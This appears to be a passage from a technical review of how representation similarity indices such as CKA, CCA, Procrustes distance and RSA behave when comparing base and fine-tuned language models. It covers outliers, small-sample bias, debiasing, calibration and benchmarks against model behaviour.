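The other test used a network trained on CIFAR-10. Davari and colleagues took the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 training images and found the boundaries a linear classifier would draw between the classes. They then moved a whole class in a direction that crossed none of those boundaries. The same classifier still identified more than 90% of the images correctly, yet they report that CKA quickly dropped to 0. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.33 for ten tight, evenly spaced classes, so the classes in this network must have been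 fairly spread out. Fine-tuning could plausibly do something similar, since training a classifier tends to push classes apart.

Moving a single image out of the 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to move much further. With more inputs, the limit is lower, but the outlier must be further out to approach it. To bring CKA down to 0.71, the outlier must be about 14 times as far out as a typical input in the 1,001-input example, and about 45 times as far out with 10,000 inputs.

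These tests moved the points by hand, so they don't show how often fine-tuning has this effect. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter some of these transformations. However, when they trained a network to change its CKA scores, a similar shift appeared that they hadn't specified.

### Is a low CKA "definitive evidence"?

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) calls a low CKA "definitive evidence that the inter-sample relational structure has been fundamentally altered", a claim we can test with the theorem. The study fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each task, it trained one model on clean data and others on data in which 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples had wrong answers, typing errors or grammatical mistakes. It then compared the clean-tuned model with each noise-tuned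 one on 1,000 test examples and reported CKA values of 0.11 to 0.42.

A CKA below 1 means that the two centred Gram matrices differ by more than a scale factor, but not necessarily that the structure has changed fundamentally. In a layer like the one in the example, moving one of 1,000 inputs to about 21 times the typical distance gives a CKA of 0.42, and moving it to 44 times gives 0.11. The distances between the other 999 inputs, which make up 99.8% of all pairs, would not change.

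Given the study's other results, a single moved example is unlikely to explain the low scores in this case. Clean models that differed only in their random seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't produce scores that low. The study also computed a centred cosine for each example. The average followed the same pattern as CKA, and one example can change an average of 1,000 cosines by only about 0.002. The study then split the test examples by whether noise had changed the model's prediction, so a single outlier could have lowered CKA in only one of the two groups. For Qwen2 on sentiment with 40% wrong labels, final-layer CKA was 0.260 for the examples with changed predictions and 0.612 for the rest.

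An outlier dimension is still a possible explanation, because it could affect the cosines and both groups' scores at once. Another is a change confined to the direction that separates positive from negative reviews. Training on 40% wrong labels cut Qwen2's accuracy from 94% to 58% and probably weakened that direction. If most of the clean model's variance lay along it, CKA would fall sharply even if every other direction stayed the same. That would be an important change, but not a reorganisation of the whole layer. The study reports neither the token position it used nor a check for outliers, so we can't tell from its CKA values which explanation is right.

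### How the other indices respond

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and suggest Procrustes distance as one, but they didn't test whether it is robust to moving points. The table compares the measures on the 1,001-input example, with the outlier at a distance of 30. It converts squared Procrustes distance d² into a similarity, 1 − d²/2. The RSA values assume that the ordinary activations follow a normal distribution.

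| Index | Only the outlier differs | Only the outlier is the same |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| RSA, squared distances, Pearson | 0.01 | 0.9998 |
| RSA, squared distances, Spearman | 0.996 | 0.01 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.04 |

A good index would score high in the first column and low in the second. Procrustes scores too low in the first and too high in the second, but its errors are smaller than CKA's because it weights directions by their variance rather than by the square of their variance. At a distance of 100, its scores are 0.32 and 0.91, so it also fails, but at larger distances than CKA does.

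RSA depends heavily on how the researcher compares the two tables. With Pearson's correlation, it does even worse than CKA here. With Spearman's, the outlier's distance makes no difference, because the outlier can disturb only the ranks of the pairs it belongs to, which are just 0.2% of the total.

Comparing distances by rank doesn't protect RSA from outlier dimensions, because these affect the distance between every pair of inputs. If one dimension determines most of the distances, it also determines their order. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to five dimensions can drive cosine and Euclidean distance in later layers, which applies directly to RSA tables built from either measure.

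CCA gives the right result in both columns because it ignores how much variance each direction has, so it would handle an outlier dimension equally well. But this example has none of the low-variance directions that distort CCA in real layers. SVCCA is less robust to outliers than CCA. If both models share an outlier dimension that accounts for over 99% of the variance in each, SVCCA keeps only that direction and gives a perfect score.

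### Taking the outliers out of the measurement

Dropping the first token is the easiest remedy for massive activations. It is enough for GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, where Sun and colleagues found them only at that token. In LLaMA2-7B, they would remain at the first full stop or line break. In Mistral-7B and Phi-2, they can also occur at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" or "of". A more general rule is to drop every row that lies more than, say, ten times the median distance from the centre in either model, and to report how many rows were dropped. Neither remedy helps with outlier dimensions.

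For those, Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, cosines agreed better with people's judgements of how similar words are, and the later layers no longer looked worse than the earlier ones. This is good evidence for standardising before computing cosines within one model, but it doesn't test CKA between two models.

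Standardising also makes the score depend on the axes, so rotating a layer's activations would change it. This is less of a problem for a base model and its tuned version, because their dimensions largely correspond. Choosing which standard deviations to use is harder. Dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations removes the effect of an outlier dimension that only one model has, but also removes any real change in how strongly the tuned model uses a dimension. Dividing both by the base model's standard deviations preserves that change, along with any outlier that fine-tuning introduced.

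Removing the largest principal components reduces the influence of both extreme data points and extreme dimensions. But the largest component of a fine-tuned classifier may well be the direction that separates the classes, which is probably what fine-tuning changed most. Also, if the researcher removes each model's own largest component, the two removed components may be unrelated.

The main objection to all these remedies is that outlier dimensions contribute to the model's predictions. Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions in the last layer to zero and measured how often each model still predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy fell from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, though two of the eight models, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, lost almost no accuracy. Setting an equal number of random dimensions to zero never changed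 accuracy by more than 0.1%. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions raised the probability of common tokens such as "the" and "in", and without them Pythia predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions dominating the cosine did not dominate behaviour. The two results are compatible because they concern different models and different definitions of an outlier, and because a dimension can matter a good deal but less than its share of the cosine suggests. CKA may therefore give outlier dimensions too much weight, but a score computed without them could miss some effects of fine-tuning, such as a change in how readily a model falls back on common words.

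Massive activations also have a function. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, but when they set them to their averages, accuracy stayed at 69%. The model's accuracy depends on these values, but not on how they vary between inputs. Dropping the rows that contain them therefore loses little information about how the model distinguishes inputs, and researchers can compare the values directly in the base and tuned models.

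Researchers who report the score both with and without the outliers don't have to decide in advance whether the outliers are noise. If a high score falls when they are removed, they were keeping it high despite a change elsewhere in the layer. If a low score rises, most of the measured change was in the outliers, and the next step is to find out whether that change affected the model's behavior.

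## How many inputs are needed, and what score counts as a change?

With too few inputs, CCA gives every pair of networks the same score, and ordinary CKA gives unrelated networks a high score.

### Where CCA stops working

Kornblith and colleagues proved that an index that ignores every invertible linear map is uninformative for a layer with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Such an index cannot distinguish between any two n × p representations X and Y, with p at least n, if the n rows of each are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others.

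1. Add p − n rows to X so that all p rows are linearly independent. The result, X⁺, is a square matrix with an inverse.
2. Do the same with Y to get Y⁺.
3. Let A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺. This matrix is invertible, and X⁺A = Y⁺.
4. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y.
5. The index ignores A, so for any third representation Z, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

X could be a layer of the base model and Y a table of random numbers, and the index would still give them the same score against Z. Centring makes the limit slightly stricter, because centred rows add up to zero and the last row therefore follows from the others. The scores are then already identical when p is n − 1. CCA therefore needs at least 770 inputs to measure anything in a BERT layer with 768 dimensions, and at least 4,098 for a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

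When the inputs only slightly outnumber the dimensions, CCA still mostly measures chance. For two unrelated layers with p dimensions each and n inputs, the average squared correlation is p/(n − 1), because the p dimensions of one layer explain that fraction of any pattern in the other on average. With 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, the average is 0.41.

SVCCA drops low-variance directions before comparing layers, so it avoids the limit if far fewer directions than inputs remain. In a layer where 20 directions hold 99% of the variance, 1,000 inputs are plenty. But this step removes few directions when a layer's variance is spread out. With 150 inputs and 4,096 dimensions of equally strong noise, the 99% rule drops only about two of the 149 available directions. Two 147-dimensional subspaces of a 149-dimensional space must share at least 145 dimensions, so SVCCA scores unrelated noise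 at about 0.99.

Keeping a fixed number of directions works better. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured the scores that various indices give independent random data. SVCCA's score hardly changed with width when it kept a small, fixed number of directions, while PWCCA's score approached its maximum once the dimensions outnumbered the inputs. But a low score on random data doesn't make SVCCA informative. When Kornblith and colleagues tried to match the layers of separately trained image networks, SVCCA didn't reveal the layer structure at any variance threshold.

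### Why ordinary CKA is too high

CKA has no strict minimum number of inputs, but its scores are biased upwards when there are few. The bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each input is compared with itself.

Suppose both layers consist of independent noise with p dimensions of variance 1. An input's inner product with itself is the sum of p squares, so it is about p. The inner product of two different inputs is the sum of p products with random signs, so it averages zero and its square averages p. The sums in the CKA formula then have two parts, one from pairing each input with itself and one from pairing different inputs.

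- **Self-pairs:** the n diagonal entries contribute about p × p each, both to the numerator and to each model's normalising sum, for a total of np².
- **Pairs of different inputs:** there are about n² of these. In the numerator their products cancel, because the two models are unrelated. In each normalising sum the entries are squared, so they contribute n²p.

CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p/(n + p)

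*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for the CKA score of unrelated noise in two layers of any widths. When both layers have width p and there are n inputs, the formula reduces to p/(n + p + 1). At a width of 4,096, unrelated noise scores 0.96 with 150 inputs and 0.29 with 10,000.

Real layers usually have lower chance scores because their variance is spread unequally across directions. If the directions have variances λ, a self-pair is about Σλ and the squares of the other entries average Σλ². The same calculation then gives a chance score of γ/(n + γ), where γ is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions introduced with the outlier formula. With 150 inputs, a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a γ of 25 has a chance score of 0.14.

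A low γ reduces the number of inputs needed, but it often means that a few directions dominate the score. Removing outlier dimensions or standardising the columns would raise γ, which would then require more inputs or a corrected estimator.

### Fine-tuning looks smaller than it is

The bias doesn't disappear when the models really are similar. Let c be the CKA that an unlimited supply of inputs would give. The pairs of different inputs now contribute c × n²p to the numerator instead of cancelling, and with γ in place of p the expected score is roughly

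CKA ≈ (γ + cn)/(γ + n)

If activations are roughly normal and γ is the same in both models, the measured change, 1 − CKA, is n/(n + γ) times the true change, 1 − c. The table shows a layer that fine-tuning changed a lot, with a true CKA of 0.25.

| Inputs | Unrelated layers, γ = 4,096 | True CKA 0.25, γ = 4,096 | True CKA 0.25, γ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
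| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Ordinary CKA needs 19 inputs per effective dimension (γ) to register 95% of the true change. That is 475 inputs when γ is 25 and about 78,000 when γ is 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed as the width grows, the score approaches 1 regardless of the true similarity.

High scores therefore need more scrutiny than low ones. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* uses the ordinary formula to look for drift away from pretraining, and correcting the bias would normally make any drift look larger. The bias is a bigger problem when the goal is to show that little changed. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) uses the ordinary formula to measure how much of a pretrained vision-language model's geometry remains after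 fine-tuning for robot control. It treats a high score on text tokens as a sign of preserved language understanding, and too few inputs would inflate that score.

The bias also varies between layers. *VLA-Trace* (2026), another study of robot-control models, averages CKA over layers to get one drift score per checkpoint. Ordinary CKA would underestimate the change in layers with a high γ, so those layers would add too little to such an average.

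This bias probably doesn't explain why CKA so often falls in the last layers. In the Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia models from the previous section, a few components held most of the variance in the middle layers, but the variance was spread over more components at the very end. The effective dimension should therefore be higher in the last layers, so the bias would raise CKA there and partly hide the fall.

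### Removing the self-pairs

The standard correction leaves the self-pairs out. Set the diagonals of the two uncentred Gram matrices K and L to zero, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows. The debiased HSIC is

HSICᵤ = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σkᵢ)(Σlᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σkᵢlᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first term sums the products for pairs of different inputs, and the other two do the centring, still leaving out each input's pairing with itself. Debiased CKA uses this quantity in place of HSIC in the CKA formula. It needs at least four inputs and can be slightly negative when the models are unrelated. Song and colleagues derived the estimator in 2007, and Kornblith and colleagues adopted it in an updated version of their paper.

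Murphy and colleagues show how much debiasing CKA can matter. They compared the layers of two image networks with human brain recordings made while people looked at pictures. They then shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different picture. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI scans, and didn't fall at all for MEG, which records magnetic fields outside the head. Debiased CKA was zero for both kinds of shuffled recording. With the correct pairing, it showed a small similarity for fMRI and none for MEG.

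Some work on language models already uses debiased CKA, though not consistently. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) trains the parts of one network to imitate those of another. It uses debiased CKA when GPT-2 Small imitates GPT-2 Large, but ordinary CKA for its other pairs.

Debiasing adds almost no computation, so there is little reason to report ordinary CKA without it. It corrects the average error from having few inputs, but the score still varies from one sample of inputs to the next.

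### When only some dimensions are recorded

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that debiased CKA is too low when the recorded dimensions are a sample from a larger population. This is the normal situation in neuroscience, where electrodes reach only some of the neurons. If the two samples contain Qₐ and Q_b independently chosen neurons from populations with effective dimensions γₐ and γ_b, debiased CKA shrinks by a factor of about

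1/√[(1 + (γₐ − 1)/Qₐ)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)]

Two identical populations with an effective dimension of 300 would have a CKA of only 0.40 if the researcher recorded 200 neurons from each. The cause is similar to the bias from pairing inputs with themselves, but here the pairs are of neurons. When a model's HSIC with itself is written as a sum over pairs of neurons, the pairs that match a neuron with itself make up too large a share of the sum in a small sample. This inflates CKA's denominator. The estimator Chun and colleagues propose leaves out these pairs as well as terms with repeated inputs.

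Fine-tuning studies rarely need this second correction, because a researcher can usually record every dimension of a layer, leaving no larger population to estimate. If limited memory forces them to keep only 500 of 4,096 dimensions, they would normally keep the same 500 in both models. The two samples are then not independent, so the shrinkage formula no longer applies.

### Calibration by shuffling

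Gröger and colleagues offer a correction that works for any index with a known maximum. It estimates the chance score directly from the data.

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, compute the score again, and repeat at least 200 times.
3. Take as the threshold τ the value that about 5% of all these scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

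This works for CKA because of the form of its bias. If chance raises the score by a fraction b of the gap between the true score and 1, then (s − b)/(1 − b) recovers the true score from the measured score s. Calibration uses the threshold τ instead of b. Since τ is slightly larger, the calibrated score is slightly too low, but in their tests it closely matched debiased CKA.

A rough check of linear CKA doesn't require shuffling, because the average of ordinary CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly √(gₓg_y)/(n − 1), where gₓ and g_y are the participation ratios of the two centred samples. Calibration is more useful for Procrustes distance and PWCCA, which have no simple correction. Common forms of RSA hardly need it, since they leave out the diagonal, and Gröger and colleagues found that RSA's chance score stays near zero at every width.

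Calibration changed the conclusion of a well-known 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, which reported that vision and language models become more similar as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images, using the best-matching layers for each pair. The table gives the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability.

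| Index | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last index measures how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its chance score is 10/(n − 1), about 1% here, and doesn't depend on width. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance after calibration, but the trend mostly disappeared for the other indices.

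Debiased CKA also lost its trend, probably because removing self-pairs doesn't correct for searching over layers. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and the best of many chance scores is higher than the best of a few. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once, find the best match again, and calibrate the maximum score.

Fine-tuning studies often look for the layer with the lowest similarity score, and noise makes the change in that layer look larger than it is. Shuffling rows can't correct this, because it measures how similar unrelated layers look, not how much an unchanged layer's score varies.

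### Reference points for a tuned model

Shuffling the rows gives the low end of the scale, but almost any tuned model will score well above it, since it began as a copy of the base model. A significant p-value against shuffled rows shows only that fine-tuning didn't erase everything. The high end, a score of 1 for a model compared with itself, isn't much help either, because any training at all will lower the score a little. Whether 0.93 is a large change depends on what scores other kinds of training would have produced.

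The most useful comparison is between two tuning runs that differ only in random seed, a baseline Ding and colleagues also use. In the study of noisy tuning data discussed in the previous section, this comparison showed that ordinary variation between runs did not cause the low scores.

Seed runs can also separate what fine-tuning does every time from what it does by accident. Suppose each run makes the same common change plus a change of its own, unrelated to the others. For small changes, 1 − CKA adds up roughly like a squared distance. The base and a tuned model differ by the common change and one accidental change, while two tuned models differ by two accidental changes. The common change is therefore about

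(1 − CKA between base and tuned) − ½(1 − CKA between tuned and tuned)

If the base–tuned score is 0.90 and the tuned–tuned score is 0.94, the common part is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, or 70% of the measured change. If the scores are 0.97 and 0.94, the common part is zero, so CKA detects no change common to the runs. The accidental part may still matter, as it did for the BERT models with different seeds.

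Even a repeatable change may have little to do with the task. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate, would show how much the score falls regardless of the task. If tuning on medical advice and tuning on cooking questions both give 0.90 on the same inputs, the size of the change isn't specific to medicine, though its direction might be.

Kornblith and colleagues made this kind of comparison with image networks trained from scratch. Networks trained on two different sets of photographs developed similar early layers, while untrained networks were much less similar to either. An untrained network differs from shuffled rows as a control because it receives the same inputs in the same order, so its score includes the similarity that comes from the inputs themselves. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) uses both controls when testing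 a range of similarity measures.

Several runs of each kind are better than one. Ten networks give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each network appears in nine of them. Kornblith and colleagues report jackknife errors for some of their comparisons, which come from recomputing a result with one unit left out at a time. Leaving out a whole network, with all its pairs, accounts for this overlap.

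### An interval for the score

A confidence interval shows how much the score would vary with another sample of inputs from the same source. The usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws n inputs with replacement and recomputes the score for each draw.

For CKA, bootstrapping the inputs brings back the bias. A bootstrap sample contains some inputs more than once, and a pair of copies has the same effect as an input paired with itself. These pairs lie off the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where the debiased formula doesn't remove them. There are n − 1 such entries on average, almost as many as on the diagonal, so the bootstrap scores centre on a value that is too high. The researcher can leave out every pair of copies, or avoid copies by drawing random halves of the inputs without replacement. For a simple average, the standard deviation across such halves equals the standard error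 of the full sample, and for debiased CKA it should be a good approximation.

To compare two layers, the researcher should use the same draws of inputs for both and compute an interval for the difference between their scores. The layers' separate intervals can overlap even when the scores reliably differ, because the same unusual inputs often raise or lower both. None of these intervals accounts for variation from a change of domain or a different training seed.

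### Why tokens of one text don't count separately

Using every token as a row turns a hundred texts of 100 tokens into 10,000 rows, but these are not 10,000 independent inputs. Tokens from one text share a topic and style, and in a transformer they also draw on each other's activations, so they often differ from the overall average in the same ways. *VISion On Request* (2026) uses image tokens as rows to compute CKA between the layers of one vision-language model.

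This creates a bias that debiased CKA does not remove. Suppose that a share a of each layer's variance is the same for all tokens of a text, and that the two models are otherwise unrelated. Two tokens of one text then have a large inner product in both models, much as a token has with itself. In a large collection of texts, such pairs would be a negligible fraction of the total, but among 100 texts they make up 1%. If the variance is spread evenly over p dimensions and the texts are long, debiased CKA comes to about

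a²p/(a²p + N)

where N is the number of texts. With a at one half, p at 4,096 and 100 texts, two unrelated models score 0.91. Adding more tokens per text doesn't help, because the number of tokens isn't in the formula. With 100 effective dimensions instead of 4,096, the score would be 0.20, which is still far from zero.

The simplest solution is to use one row per text, either from a single token position or from an average over tokens. A researcher who needs every token can remove all pairs from the same text, not just the self-pairs, and draw whole texts when computing an interval. For shuffling, Gröger and colleagues say that grouped samples need permutations that preserve the groups. Shuffling single tokens would break up the texts and make the chance score too low. Whole texts can be shuffled instead if they have the same number of tokens.

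## Why do the indices disagree, and which one best follows behaviour?

Even with plenty of inputs and no outliers, two indices can disagree about the same layer because they weight its large and small directions differently. Researchers can't tell from the formulas alone which weighting is right, so they have to compare the scores with the network's behaviour. Ding and colleagues proposed a systematic way to do this in 2021. Their language models were all versions of BERT, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but later benchmarks still build on the method.

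### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of a pretrained BERT model, starting with the smallest. They measured the distance between the remaining components and the full representation, and trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With all 768 components, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

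For each index, they counted a deletion as detectable once the distance it caused exceeded the index's average distance between BERT models pretrained from different random seeds.

| Index | Components deleted before it registered a change | Components left | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 350 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

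By the time CKA registered anything, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

These thresholds depend on the baseline as well as the index. Separately pretrained models differ a lot, but *ReSi* notes that fine-tuning one BERT model with different seeds changes it relatively little. If the baseline were the difference between two such fine-tuning runs, every index should detect the deletion sooner, and the order of the three could change.

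### Changing the random seed

PWCCA's sensitivity to small components has a drawback. In another test, Ding and colleagues compared each layer of a pretrained BERT model with every layer of the same model and of a second model that differed only in its seed, averaging the results over five pairs of models. They expected matching layers of the two models to be fairly close, since the models had the same architecture and training data.

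Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network, so the random seed affected PWCCA distance more than even large differences in depth did. CKA did much better. It placed layer 7 of the first model closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance was in between, and distinguished layers once they were four or five apart.

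Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialisation puts noise into the small components. Layers of the same network tend to preserve this noise, so CCA, which gives small components a lot of weight, rates those layers as very similar.

This failure is probably less serious for fine-tuning. A tuned model keeps most of its base's noise, so comparing the two is more like comparing layers of one network than comparing separately pretrained models. Any noise that fine-tuning adds would still affect PWCCA.

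### Ranking models by behaviour

Both tests rely on assumptions about which changes matter, and the assumption about seeds is doubtful because models that differ only in their seeds can behave quite differently. Ding and colleagues therefore used the benchmark described at the start. It checks whether an index's distances from a reference model rank the other models in the same order as their differences in accuracy from that model. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

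The study used several collections of models. One combined all 12 layers of ten pretrained BERT models, and another combined ten seeds with 14 levels of component deletion. A third contained 100 BERT models tuned from the same base with different seeds on MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset used in several earlier studies. The last contained 100 smaller BERT models, from ten pretraining seeds with ten tuning seeds each.

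| What varies | Measure of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Classifier: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Classifier: film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Classifier: film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
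| Pretraining and tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA did best at detecting differences between layers despite variation between seeds, and PWCCA did best when the deleted components were small. Procrustes came first only on antonyms, but it never came last. Its main advantage is consistency, since its average over the six rows is only slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

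The HANS row is the most relevant to fine-tuning. The subset used here contains sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The 100 models scored similarly on ordinary MNLI examples, but their accuracy on this subset ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

The representations came from ordinary MNLI examples, but the indices could partly predict how models would differ on HANS examples, a kind of input missing from the measurement. How well they did so varied greatly between layers. The table adds plain mean CCA, which Ding and colleagues report in an appendix.

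| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 | 0.405 | 0.388 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 0.506 | 0.552 | 0.555 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.647 | 0.653 |
| 10 | 0.536 | 0.437 | 0.559 | 0.612 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.574 | 0.609 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 | 0.581 |

In layers 6 and 7, CKA was slightly more closely related to accuracy on HANS than the other indices were, but in the last layer it had little relation to it. When Ding and colleagues resampled the models, PWCCA outperformed Procrustes, and Procrustes outperformed CKA, by statistically significant margins in layers 8 to 12, but only sometimes in earlier layers.

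One likely reason for CKA's collapse is that the largest components of the last layer separate the three MNLI answers, on which all the models mostly agree. The differences that make some models rely on shared words would then lie in smaller components. Ding and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The result is still a reason for caution in fine-tuning studies, because many of them use CKA and base their main conclusions on the last few layers.

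None of the indices worked well on antonyms or numerical reasoning, and the correlations for numerical reasoning were not statistically significant at most layers. The indices also worked poorly on 100 image networks trained from different seeds, whose accuracy on corrupted photographs had an average correlation of 0.060 with Procrustes distance and 0.057 with CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these tests than on HANS, or that variation from pretraining and tuning together is harder to capture.

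### Tuned models compared with each other

The HANS test compares tuned models with another tuned model, not with the base model they all came from. Including the base model would have been difficult because it has no trained MNLI classifier and therefore no accuracy on HANS.

This matters because fine-tuning on the same task probably produces a large change shared by all 100 models. Comparing two tuned models mostly cancels out that change and leaves the differences due to the seed. In a comparison with the base, the shared change is part of every score and may be most of it. An index that ranks the small differences between runs well may not measure the larger change well. PWCCA's result on HANS is good evidence for using it to find which of several tuning runs behaves unusually, but only indirect evidence for using it to measure how far a model has moved from its base.

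A direct test would use a base model that can already partly do the task, such as a language model that answers questions. A researcher could tune it on several datasets, measure each tuned model's distance from the base with each index, and check whether the most distant models are the ones whose answers changed most. All the runs should be the same length. Otherwise, longer training would tend to increase both the distance and the change in answers, and almost any index would do well.

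### ReSi: 24 measures and six tests

The *ReSi* benchmark is much broader, covering 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets across language, images and graphs (data made of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). It uses only the last hidden layer, whose activations feed the classifier, except when it compares layers.

Two of its six tests use the models' predictions. One correlates each index with the difference in accuracy between two models, and the other with how much their individual predictions differ. The other four use models that ought to fall into a known pattern:

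- **Random labels:** models trained on correct labels should be distinguishable from models trained on partly or fully random ones.
- **Shortcuts:** models trained with a hint that gives away the answer should be distinguishable from models trained with a useless hint.
- **Altered data:** models trained on different amounts of altered text or images should be distinguishable from each other.
- **Depth:** similarity between two layers of one network should fall as the distance between them grows.

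No index was best for all three kinds of data. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out. Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of nearest neighbours that each input has in the two models, did best for images.

The index that ranks first in a test can still perform poorly. The shortcut test for BERT on film reviews used three groups of five models and scored each index on how well it ranked pairs from the same group as more similar than pairs from different groups. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.29. Jaccard similarity did best with 0.64, followed by RSA with 0.47, Procrustes with 0.43 and CKA with 0.38. Most of the popular indices barely separated the groups, even though shortcuts are one of the main things a researcher would want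 to detect in a fine-tuned model.

*ReSi* also includes two language models, ALBERT and SmolLM2, a newer model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each model's tuned versions all come from one base, as in the HANS test. The table shows how well each index followed differences in the tuned models' predictions, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to each answer. PWCCA has no result for film reviews because of numerical problems.

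| Index | ALBERT, MNLI | ALBERT, film reviews | SmolLM2, MNLI | SmolLM2, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| SVCCA | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| PWCCA | −0.17 | – | 0.53 | – |
| RSA | 0.23 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Procrustes, unit norm | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Procrustes, original size | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

For both models, the best index differs between the two tasks. On MNLI, PWCCA ranks second for SmolLM2 and last for ALBERT. The rankings vary even though this should be a fairly easy test, since the classifier computes its predictions directly from these activations.

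The last two rows differ only in whether the researcher first scales both representations to the same overall size. Skipping this step raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.76 in one case and from 0.39 to 0.60 in another, and never lowered it. CKA and the usual form of Procrustes distance discard the overall size of the activations, which apparently carried information about the predictions. Four columns are too few to establish a general rule, but computing Procrustes distance both ways takes almost no extra computation.

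CKA may well be good at detecting large changes but poor at detecting subtle ones. This would explain why it did worst in the last layer on HANS but ranked first for language in *ReSi*, which mostly uses the last layer. HANS measures a subtle difference between models that perform about equally well on ordinary examples. *ReSi* includes much larger differences, such as those between models trained on correct labels and models trained on random ones, and these are more likely to affect the largest components.

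### Is accuracy a good enough standard?

One objection to these tests is that accuracy is too crude a measure of behaviour. Two models can both answer 60% of questions correctly but get different questions right. Because their accuracy is the same, an index that gives them a low similarity score does worse on a benchmark based on accuracy, even though their behaviour differs.

Ding and colleagues partly address this by using the most accurate model as the reference. If two models are each 95% accurate, one can be right where the other is wrong on at most 10% of examples, so a small difference in accuracy guarantees similar behaviour. This guarantee is weak on HANS, where even the best model was less than 60% accurate, because two models with 60% accuracy could differ on as many as 80% of examples.

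Their other reply is that no single test should decide the matter. An index has to reflect every way two models differ, while each test measures only one, so they expect correlations well below 1 and look for an index that does consistently well across many tests. They also considered dropping similarity indices and defining the difference between two models as their difference on a few tasks, but they object that a small set of tasks can miss differences that an index based on the whole representation might reveal.

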